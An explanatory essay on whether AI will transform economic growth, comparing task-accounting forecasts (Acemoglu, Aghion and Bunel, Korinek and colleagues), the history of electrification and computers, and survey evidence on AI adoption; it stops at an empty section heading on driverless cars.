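# Does fast AI progress in some sectors transform the whole economy, and which outcomes speed up?

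## What it means to go from one fast-moving measure to the whole economy

Economic growth is the rise over time in what a country produces. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and that neither electricity nor the internet changed that long-run rate. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does many kinds of mental work, from programming to mathematical proof, and economists disagree about whether it will raise the rate. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) finds that forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

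Some measures of output have already multiplied, while broader measures have moved much less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that programmers who adopted the full range of AI coding tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but put out only 1.3 times as many software releases. An unreleased OpenAI model produced solutions or progress on 372 long-standing mathematical problems within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). US productivity growth has risen from about 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, and the economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates the start of that rise to a time when AI investment was still small.

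Lines of code, releases, solved problems and national output are all outcomes, meaning quantities we can measure over time. How a speedup in one of the first three affects national output depends on several steps in between, each with its own terms.

### From a task to the national total

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reviewing a contract. A job consists of many tasks. A sector is a group of producers that sell similar things, so hospitals and clinics belong to the health care sector regardless of which tasks they involve.

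Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces; "real" GDP takes out inflation, as The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains. Statisticians try to count only final output, meaning what reaches the end user, so that they don't count intermediate output twice. They count a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Much of what AI has multiplied so far is also intermediate. Somebody still has to turn lines of code, draft contracts and research hypotheses into a working program, a signed agreement or a medicine. A mathematical proof usually has no price, so it enters GDP mainly through the salaries and computing that went into finding it.

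A sector's size also matters, because its contribution to national growth is roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of output. Software spending is about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), so a year in which software output grew by half would add roughly one percentage point to GDP growth. To add that much again the next year, software would have to keep growing as fast, and its share of spending could not shrink as its products became cheaper.

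Productivity is output per unit of input, and it has two main kinds. Labour productivity is GDP per hour worked, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes as the most common measure. A bakery that makes 200 loaves in ten hours of work has a labour productivity of 20 loaves an hour. If the owner buys a second oven and the same ten hours now yield 250 loaves, labour productivity rises by a quarter, but some of the gain comes from having more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital includes equipment, buildings and software. It rises only by the gain that remains after economists account for the extra oven, so RAND defines it as a residual. If the bakers had instead scheduled the old oven better, the whole gain would have counted as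 TFP growth. The distinction matters for AI because data centres are capital, and a country could raise its output per hour for some time just by building many of them.

The dispute depends most on the remaining term, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) define it as the percentage by which buyers shift their relative purchases towards an input when it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another. The elasticity between left shoes and right shoes is zero, because shoppers want them in pairs at any price. Between food and other goods it is below one. When food was scarce, its price was so high that people spent a larger share of their income on it. Between factory goods and handmade goods it is above one, and people spent a growing share of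 their income on factory goods as these became plentiful.

A small calculation shows how much turns on which side of one the number falls. Take two inputs, machine-written code X and human review L, that each start at a quantity of 1 and account for half of the cost. A standard formula for output is

Y = (½·X^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε,

where ε is the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate ε at 0.25 between AI-generated work and the human effort at the next stage of software production, which makes ρ equal to −3. Now let code rise tenfold while review stays fixed. Output rises by 26 percent, and if code went on rising without limit the gain would still round to 26 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the same tenfold rise would more than quadruple output, and there would be no ceiling. The equal cost shares are an assumption for the sake of the example, but the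 pattern holds for any split: below one, the input that has not grown sets a limit on the whole. An essential task that improves slowly, as review does here, is a weak link.

### A higher level, a higher rate, and a rate that keeps rising

People who say that AI will "boost growth" can mean at least three different things. Output may jump once and then grow at its old rate. The growth rate may rise and stay at a higher level. Or the growth rate may keep rising. The table follows four imaginary economies that all start with an output of 100.

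| Economy | Output after 10 years | Output after 30 years | Growth in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2 percent a year | 122 | 181 | 2% |
| Growth of 2 percent, plus a single 10 percent jump in the first year | 134 | 199 | 2% |
| Growth of 3 percent a year from the start | 134 | 243 | 3% |
| Growth of 2 percent in the first year, rising by 0.2 points every year | 133 | 418 | 7.8% |

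After ten years, the economies in the last three rows are within about 1 percent of one another in size. Their sizes that year would not show which had only jumped and which was on its way to quadrupling. Yearly growth rates would help, but they can also mislead. The economy with the jump grows by 12 percent in its first year, by far the highest rate for any of these rows, and then grows at a constant rate.

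A one-time gain in the level of output usually takes several years to arrive as a technology spreads, and during that time it looks like a higher growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts several published estimates into annual rates. For example, a 7 percent gain in GDP over ten years adds 0.68 percentage points to growth each year. In the paper's version of that scenario, growth returns to its historical trend from 2036 onwards. Extrapolating the higher rate beyond 2035 would mistake a one-time gain in output for a permanent increase in growth.

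An outcome accelerates when its growth rate rises. The economy that moves from 2 to 3 percent growth accelerates once, and the one in the bottom row accelerates every year. Fast growth alone doesn't show acceleration. Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. A rise of that size over fifty years is about 45 percent a year, and an outcome can grow at that pace for decades without accelerating.

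Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising, so that each doubling of output takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two versions. In the first, the growth rate increases without bound but output stays finite at every date; in the second, output reaches infinity within a finite time. Physics rules out the second, as they note, and exponential growth can't last forever either. They treat both versions as benchmarks that a real economy might resemble for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. The later version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) illustrates the milder kind with robots that build robots, which double their numbers in one year and, having become better at building, triple them in the next.

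### What would count as a transformation

An economy-wide transformation means that total output grows for years at several times its historical rate, with a matching change in how people work. Output per person in the United States has historically grown 2 percent a year, so sustained growth of 6 or 8 percent would qualify. Income doubles in nine years at 8 percent growth, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Countries such as China have sustained such fast growth for decades while catching up with richer countries, but no country already at the technological frontier has. The nearest precedent for a lasting change in growth at the frontier is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year.

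*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) lists a far higher proposed threshold, annual growth of at least 30 percent, which is about ten times the industrial-age average and would double output in under three years. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* calls growth of about that tenfold size "explosive" whether or not the rate is still rising, so the word has two meanings in this literature. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a problem with thresholds based on tasks, such as AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks that people did in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks. Automating a large share of work is therefore compatible with the growth rates of the past two centuries.

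A growth forecast means little unless its author names the outcome, the starting rate and the date. The outcome matters because even broad measures can move differently. A boom in data centre construction, for example, can raise GDP in the year of building while TFP stays flat. The starting rate matters because "growth will double" means growth of about 3 percent if it refers to the earlier pace of US productivity, and about 4 percent if it refers to income per person. The date matters because a single quarter can't establish a long-run growth rate. Official GDP growth was 4.3 percent at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second. The economy actually grew by 1.1 percent in those three months, and the annual rate shows how much it would grow if that pace lasted a full year.

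The boldest public predictions are often vague about which outcome they mean and by when. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent growth a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more in the coming decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has spoken of economies that double, which OODA Loop takes to mean growth of 100 percent a year in the 2030s. The scenarios that Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) published through the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, are a more useful model because each has an outcome and an end date. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme one, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work.

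### Four positions, and where they part

One view is that AI will cause a small, one-time rise in the level of output, because the tasks it makes cheaper account for a modest share of total spending. The economist Daron Acemoglu puts the rise at under 2 percent over ten years, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025).

Other economists expect larger gains, but only after a long wait. Firms have to redesign work and retrain people before they benefit from a new technology, so its diffusion, the spread from first use to general and intensive use, can take decades. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points to the "productivity J-curve", an early period when firms make large investments that the statistics don't capture.

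Charles Jones is a leading advocate of the view that unautomated tasks hold back growth. In this view, however fast AI improves at some tasks, the weak links among the others limit total output, and growth picks up only as machines take over the vast majority of tasks.

Those who predict rapid transformation rely mainly on a feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more research and eventually most other labour. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, Davidson and co-authors argue that such loops could make growth explosive.

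Jones holds more than one of these views. The slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) present a model that includes both the feedback from automated research and the drag from weak links, and their summary reads "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Much of the disagreement between the last two camps is therefore about timing, whereas the small-gains camp also disputes how large the gains will eventually be.

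Those who expect small gains think that for at least a decade AI will be able to do only a small share of the economy's work at lower cost than people. Advocates of rapid transformation expect that share to approach the whole. Covering many tasks may matter more than superhuman skill at a narrow set, according to an analysis by the economist Ben Jones that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

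They also differ on the elasticity of substitution. Trammell and Korinek put the current elasticity between labour and capital at no more than one. Their central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. If it does, the ceiling in the code-and-review example disappears. If people still do some essential work, the ceiling remains, and we can infer little about the total from even an extraordinary rise in a single outcome.

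Everyone in the debate accepts that firms need time to adopt a technology. They disagree about whether firms will adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity, or whether AI will shorten the process by doing part of the work of reorganising firms.

The most technical disagreement concerns the returns to research. Suppose AI improves at a rate that depends on how capable it already is. World Commerce Review's article explains that growth in capability then fades towards zero if each improvement is harder to achieve than the last, and keeps accelerating if improvements become easier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly argues that growth slows when a round of progress yields less than the next round requires. Even self-sustaining acceleration may stay confined to a few fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers it more likely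 in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. In that case, software or mathematics could advance rapidly for years while most of the tasks that make up GDP continued at their usual pace.

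## The case for small gains: adding up savings task by task

Economists who expect small gains from AI usually list the work that AI makes cheaper, estimate the saving on each piece and compare the total with GDP. The economists Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and note that most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity rely on it. Those forecasts range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, so the method doesn't always produce a small estimate, but it does make clear which assumptions a large one requires.

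### Hulten's theorem

The addition rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If markets work efficiently and the improvements are small, then

TFP growth = Σ (sales of sector i ÷ GDP) × (productivity gain in sector i),

where Σ means adding up over all sectors.

US software spending is roughly 2 percent of GDP. If firms in a sector with sales of that size produce 10 percent more from the same inputs, national TFP rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 percent. This calculation counts how productively firms make software that somebody uses, not how many lines of code they write, so the rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found is a better guide than the much larger rise in code.

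Each sector's weight is its total sales, including sales to other firms, divided by GDP, so the weights add up to more than one. In a country whose only final product is bread, suppose bakeries sell $100 of bread, which is also the country's GDP, and buy $40 of flour from mills. The weights are then 1.0 for the bakeries and 0.4 for the mills. If the mills can make the same flour with 10 percent fewer inputs, they free $4 worth of inputs for making more bread, or 4 percent of GDP. If the bakeries can make 10 percent more bread from the same flour and other inputs, GDP rises by 10 percent.

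With the theorem, economists can measure the gain from saving labor without tracing which industries hire the displaced workers. When a mill needs fewer workers, some of them take other jobs. In an efficient economy, an extra worker adds output worth the same wage in every industry, so the country gains the wages the mill saves, wherever those workers end up.

The 2 percent sector shows why the calculation is restricted to small changes. If productivity there rises 10 percent, the national gain is 0.20 percent measured by the extra output, 0.19 percent by the change in logarithms, and 0.18 percent by the money saved on the old output. If productivity doubles, the same three measures give 2, 1.4 and 1 percent. Which is most accurate depends on how much more people buy once the price has halved, and the weights don't measure that.

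### What the railways saved

The classic calculation of this kind, which predates the theorem, is the economic historian Robert Fogel's 1964 estimate of what railways had contributed to the US economy. Fogel tested the common presumption among earlier historians that railways were indispensable by asking how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same freight without them. Rivers and canals would have been only moderately more expensive on most common routes, and he put the saving from railways at no more than 5 percent of gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux*. Holding the amount of freight fixed pushes the estimate up, since shippers facing higher rates would have sent less.

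The main modern objection is that nineteenth-century markets did not work efficiently. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) compares counties whose access to markets improved by different amounts as the railway network spread. It finds that without railways, US productivity would have been 25 percent lower in 1880 and 28 percent lower in 1890. According to Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*, Fogel's method implies a loss of about 3 percent for 1880.

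The gap comes mostly from businesses that were too small. Suppose a factory can't borrow enough to expand, so that one more dollar of labour and materials would yield $1.20 of goods. A railway brings it new customers, the factory grows, and the country gains 20 cents on every extra dollar of inputs, on top of any savings on freight. Fogel's method leaves out the 20 cents because it assumes an efficient economy, where the factory would already have expanded until the last dollar of inputs yielded only a dollar of goods.

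This result does not justify multiplying forecasts for AI by eight. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarising an earlier version of the study, attributes much of the railways' effect to a larger national population, which AI has no obvious way of repeating. As with the railways, though, savings on individual tasks can misstate the total gain. They will understate it if AI lets capable but undersized firms grow, and may overstate it if AI mostly entrenches firms that already face little competition.

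### Acemoglu's four factors

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, published in final form in 2025, applies Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of sectors. It multiplies four numbers, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists alongside other forecasters' numbers.

The first is the share of GDP that comes from tasks "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could substantially reduce the time they take. Acemoglu uses 20 percent, based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks language models could help with.

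Using AI on an exposed task may not be worth the cost, so the second number is the share of exposed tasks on which it would be profitable within ten years. Acemoglu uses 23 percent, which Svanberg and colleagues estimated for computer vision, the analysis of images by machine, at the costs US firms faced at the time. Multiplying the first two numbers implies that AI would be used in 4.6 percent of the economy.

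The third number is the saving in labour cost on each of these tasks, 27 percent. It is the average of a 40 percent gain in an experiment with analysts and a 14 percent gain among customer service workers. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because its task was too narrow.

The fourth number, 53.5 percent, is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks. A firm that saves 27 percent on wages still pays for its offices and equipment, and its total cost falls by only about 14 percent. Hence

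0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent more TFP after ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more, because higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment.

Acemoglu thinks even this figure is probably too high. The experiments behind it studied tasks that are easy to learn, where success is clear and a machine can pick up good practice from examples. An agent who helps a customer reset a password knows within a minute whether the advice worked, while a manager who decides to enter a new market may not know for years, and much of what matters to that decision is particular to the firm. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* classes many of the tasks AI will affect later as hard to learn, like the manager's. If half of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved half as much on them (round numbers chosen for illustration),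 the estimate would fall from 0.66 to about 0.5 percent.

This case is hard to dismiss because the four numbers being multiplied are all fractions, so a low value for any one of them makes the product small. Impressive results on a task raise only the third number, which can't exceed one.

### The same formula, ten times the answer

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula:

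0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068,

or 6.8 percent over ten years and about 0.68 percentage points a year. The inputs that make the difference become clear if we change Acemoglu's one at a time. Raising exposure from 20 to 60 percent lifts the ten-year gain from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. Raising the profitable share from 23 to 50 percent brings it to 4.3 percent, and the larger cost saving brings it to 6.4 percent. The labour share supplies the small remainder.

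Aghion and Bunel chose the highest of three estimates of exposure to AI for the United States and other advanced countries. Two studies that rated individual tasks found exposure of 18.5 and 19.9 percent. The third rated the abilities that work requires and found around 60 percent in the United States. It measured the share of tasks exposed, not their share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the two shares are similar. Choosing the third estimate triples their result, which makes the choice a weak point in their analysis.

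Aghion and Bunel make a stronger case about profitability. Acemoglu's estimate that AI would be profitable for 23 percent of exposed tasks implies that it will be no cheaper to use in ten years than when Svanberg and colleagues did their study. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which would make AI profitable for about half of exposed tasks after a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Changing only the 23 percent in Acemoglu's calculation to 50 percent raises the ten-year gain to about 1.4 percent, which is double the original but still small.

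They estimate the cost saving by including the programmers and using the higher gain that customer service workers reached after a few months with the tool. Their result ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year across the plausible values of all the inputs. The low end is about the same as Acemoglu's estimate.

Aghion and Bunel check their estimate against the effects of earlier technologies on labour productivity. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe during the electricity wave of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the digital wave that began in the mid-1990s. Both figures are broadly similar to their 0.68 for AI, though the historical figures measure output per hour and so include the effect of extra equipment. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from AI to be temporary too, ending once every firm has adopted it for the tasks where it is profitable.

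### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute scenarios mentioned earlier come from an extended version of the same calculation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents a model that starts from Hulten's theorem and adds investment, wages and unemployment. Its co-author Charles Jones advocates the weak-link view, and Acemoglu commented on a draft.

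In the model, reviewing contracts is an example of a task, and a single review is an instance of that task. AI can affect some share of tasks, firms use it on some share of the instances, and each use lowers the cost by some amount. In the middle scenario, called "substantial", the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a TFP gain of about 3 percent.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
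|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where it is | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

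The annual rates come from the MIT Stone Center. Korinek and colleagues express the fall in cost in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), and the table shows the equivalent percentages.

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that AI takes on. This share is 4 percent in the modest scenario, close to Acemoglu's 4.6, and 30 percent in the extreme scenario, the same as in Aghion and Bunel's central estimate. The extreme scenario yields twice the TFP gain of Aghion and Bunel's estimate in a little over half the time because each use of AI saves more and adoption is faster.

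Estimates of the saving per use also differ. The scenarios start from log gains of 0.30 to 0.45, or 35 to 57 percent more output, which Korinek and colleagues take from field trials and firms at the frontier. An Anthropic study of conversations with its model Claude found a log gain of 1.6, or nearly five times the output. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that putting the company's usage data into the same accounting framework yields 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The lower figures from trials seem the safer input, because a conversation log is better evidence of how quickly Claude produced a draft than of how long somebody spent checking it or whether anyone used it.

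By the start of 2030, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. The modest gain equals about ten extra months of ordinary growth. GDP rises by more than TFP in all three scenarios because AI makes capital more useful and firms buy more of it. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The GDP gain therefore depends partly on how readily savers and builders supply capital. In the extreme scenario, it falls from 32 to 21 percent if the supply is much less responsive, and rises to 43 percent if the supply is unlimited at an unchanged return.

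In the extreme scenario, the number of people in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, falls by more than a fifth from its mid-2026 level. Labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent, but because the economy is a third larger, total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI.

An economy-wide transformation requires growth of 15 percent to last beyond 2030, and the model can't show whether it would. This is partly because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is why they stop at 2030. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, which accounts for 62 percent of employment, and people still do physical tasks such as those of nurses and electricians. Robots would raise the ceiling, but without them a boom driven by automating cognitive work has to slow once AI does most of that work.

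The model uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, so each task limits the others. This has little effect on the total by 2030. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the four inputs gives 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. The effect would be far greater with larger savings. Even if AI did its 30 percent of the work at no cost, the model's formula implies that TFP would level off at about 49 percent above its starting point.

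Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and don't present them as predictions. All three start in mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and firms used it for about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of the economy's work. By the same formula, this implies a TFP gain so far of between 0.25 and 0.4 percent, too little to stand out in national statistics. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a weak effect in today's data is compatible with any of them.

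The same team also surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model. The median result was a GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents disagreed widely even about the simplest input, how much time AI would save on tasks that suit it. About 30 percent expected no savings, while 49 percent expected AI to cut the time at least in half. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understated what the data already showed.

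### What the sum leaves out

The formula doesn't predict what AI will be able to do, so forecasters have to supply the share of tasks it can help with, and that share affects the total more than any other input. Acemoglu's 20 percent and the extreme scenario's 50 percent both lie within the range that Eloundou and colleagues consider feasible, depending on how broadly such tasks are defined. The cost savings in both 2024 estimates come from experiments published in 2023, so the models tested were no newer than that. A small total therefore follows if AI remains useful for about a fifth of tasks and is profitable for only a minority of those, but it is not independent evidence that AI will stop there.

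The sum is also reliable only for small changes, whether gains or losses. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) found that accounting for what the sum leaves out almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

Adding up savings this way also leaves out new products. A task's weight is what people spent on it before the change, so something that didn't exist has a weight of zero, however much people later value it. Fogel could price the movement of the freight that railways carried in 1890, but a similar calculation made in 1830 would have found little to save on long-distance shipments of fresh meat, because there were hardly any. Korinek and colleagues let AI create new tasks for workers in two of their scenarios, but in their model these tasks replace some of the work that people lose and don't separately raise output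 by adding variety. A medicine that cures a previously untreatable disease would fit none of the rows in the table.

New ideas could matter more than savings on existing tasks, because they can raise productivity year after year, while each saving arrives only once. Aghion and Bunel compare AI to the invention of calculus, which helped explain the motion of projectiles and planets, and to better methods of polishing glass, which led to the discovery of microorganisms. They leave this effect out of their estimate because they see no good way to measure it. They add that a list of several million potential new materials is of little use until someone tests them in a laboratory. Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, and more than one of their reviewers thought that too low.

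## The case for slow adoption

In Acemoglu's formula and those that followed it, the gain from AI depends on the share of suitable work that people actually do with it. Some economists and historians expect that share to rise over decades, whatever models can do in the meantime. The eventual gain could still be large, but they think its timing depends mainly on how fast firms, workers and regulators change what they do, so a better model next year may not bring the gain much closer.

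### From a model to a reorganised workplace

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan based on his paper with Sayash Kapoor, describes four stages between a technical advance and its full effect. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor that writes part of the code. Early adopters use these products for tasks that require few other changes, as when someone who can't program makes a simple app. In the last stage, adaptation, people reorganise what they do around the technology. Narayanan's example for software is extreme personalisation, which could mean programs so cheap to make that each user has their own.

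The stages move at different speeds. A company can release a model to millions of people in a day, but a useful product takes longer, because a model that can do a task may not do it dependably. An AI agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time, and somebody has to find the mistakes in the rest. Narayanan warns that we can't tell from tests of models whether products are useful. Adaptation is usually slower still, because it involves contracts, training, job descriptions and sometimes the law, and each organisation has to work out its own version.

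In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have effects that nobody predicts. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had expected had not happened. They think AI's social effects are hard to predict even three to five years ahead, and even for existing models. This concession makes their theory more plausible but less useful for predicting when changes will happen. The expectation that adaptation will take decades comes from history, especially that of electricity.

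### What factories had to rebuild

The best-known account of that history is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990). In 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

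A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines therefore had to stand where the shafts ran, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts. Between 1880 and 1930, manufacturers replaced this arrangement with motors that each drove a single machine (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

Factory owners switched to electric motors in steps, which David and Wright (1999) trace in detail in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. At first, owners added motors to their existing equipment. Each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines, so the belts and layout stayed. Next, owners gave every machine its own motor. With the shafts gone, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place the machines in the order the work passed through them.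 Materials moved faster and stopped going back and forth, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

Most of the benefit came from the new layout, but to get it an owner had to replace a building and machinery that still worked. Few found that profitable before the 1920s. Electricity had also been expensive until the regional power companies cut their rates during and after the First World War. Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent. Over that decade, TFP in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year, after some thirty years at less than 1 percent. TFP growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

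Even this surge did not transform the whole economy. Over the decade, TFP rose 76 percent in manufacturing but only 14 percent in farming. In the private economy as a whole it rose 22 percent, or 2 percent a year, which was very good but well short of what income growth of 6 or 8 percent a year would require.

David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and kept workers longer while building new plants. The forty-year delay was therefore not inherent to electricity, and factory owners might have rebuilt sooner if power had been cheaper or labour more expensive.

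### Computers in the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour still grew by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points below its pace in the 1950s and 1960s (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). Growth then rose to around 2 percent by the end of the 1990s. This rise began the digital wave that Aghion and Bunel use as a benchmark for AI. The wave faded in the mid-2000s.

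David saw a repeat of electrification. Computers needed new skills, new kinds of organisation, new regulations and new habits, and societies usually take decades to develop these. The economist Daniel Sichel had a simpler explanation, which David also reports. Between 1987 and 1993 the amount of computer hardware and software in use grew by about 17 and 15 percent a year, but the income that each earned was only 0.9 and 0.7 percent of the total. Their contribution to growth was therefore

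0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year.

On Sichel's account the statistics needed no special explanation, because a fast-growing input was still a tiny part of the economy.

Sichel's reasoning, if it applies to AI, suggests that AI's economic effect should grow roughly in line with its use, whereas David's suggests that heavy use could come years before the gains, while firms are still working out how to reorganise. Weak early productivity figures are consistent with both accounts, and also with a technology that never delivers much. David called himself a cautious optimist and accepted that a recovery in productivity was not guaranteed.

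### Many users, few hours

Surveys that count the people or firms using AI give high numbers, but someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. The share of working time spent using AI is the better guide to output, and it is much lower.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports results from a quarterly US survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work in the past week, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of hours they said it saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. If users work average hours, they use AI for about a sixth of their working time.

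If workers judged their savings correctly, an extra 0.6 percent of hours saved in under two years could have added at most about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. To add that much, they would have had to spend all the saved time producing more, but some of it presumably went into longer breaks or unnecessary work.

The same researchers find in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that AI use is broad but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations and for more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But less than 3 percent of tasks have at least half of workers using it. Firms show a similar pattern. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports on a May survey of businesses in its part of the Midwest and South. The most common answer, given by 34 percent, was that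 a small share of their employees used AI regularly.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of the executives' firms used some form of AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent never used it. Eighty-nine percent reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, and the average reported gain was 0.29 percent, or about 0.1 percent a year. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25 percent.

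If the American executives are right, AI will add about 0.75 percentage points a year to their firms' productivity growth, close to what computers added in the late 1990s. These executives have predicted their own sales and hiring well, which is a reason to take them seriously. But the survey could not have picked up expectations of much larger gains. The highest answer on offer was a gain of more than 5 percent, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5 percent whether the executive expected output per worker to rise by 6 percent or to double.

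Estimates of how many firms use AI also depend heavily on the question asked. In the American part of this survey, 78 percent of firms used AI, while a US Census Bureau survey found 18 percent in December 2025. But both surveys show use rising quickly. Among the British executives, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. The current level of use supports the case for slow adoption better than the trend does.

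### Twenty years of driverless cars

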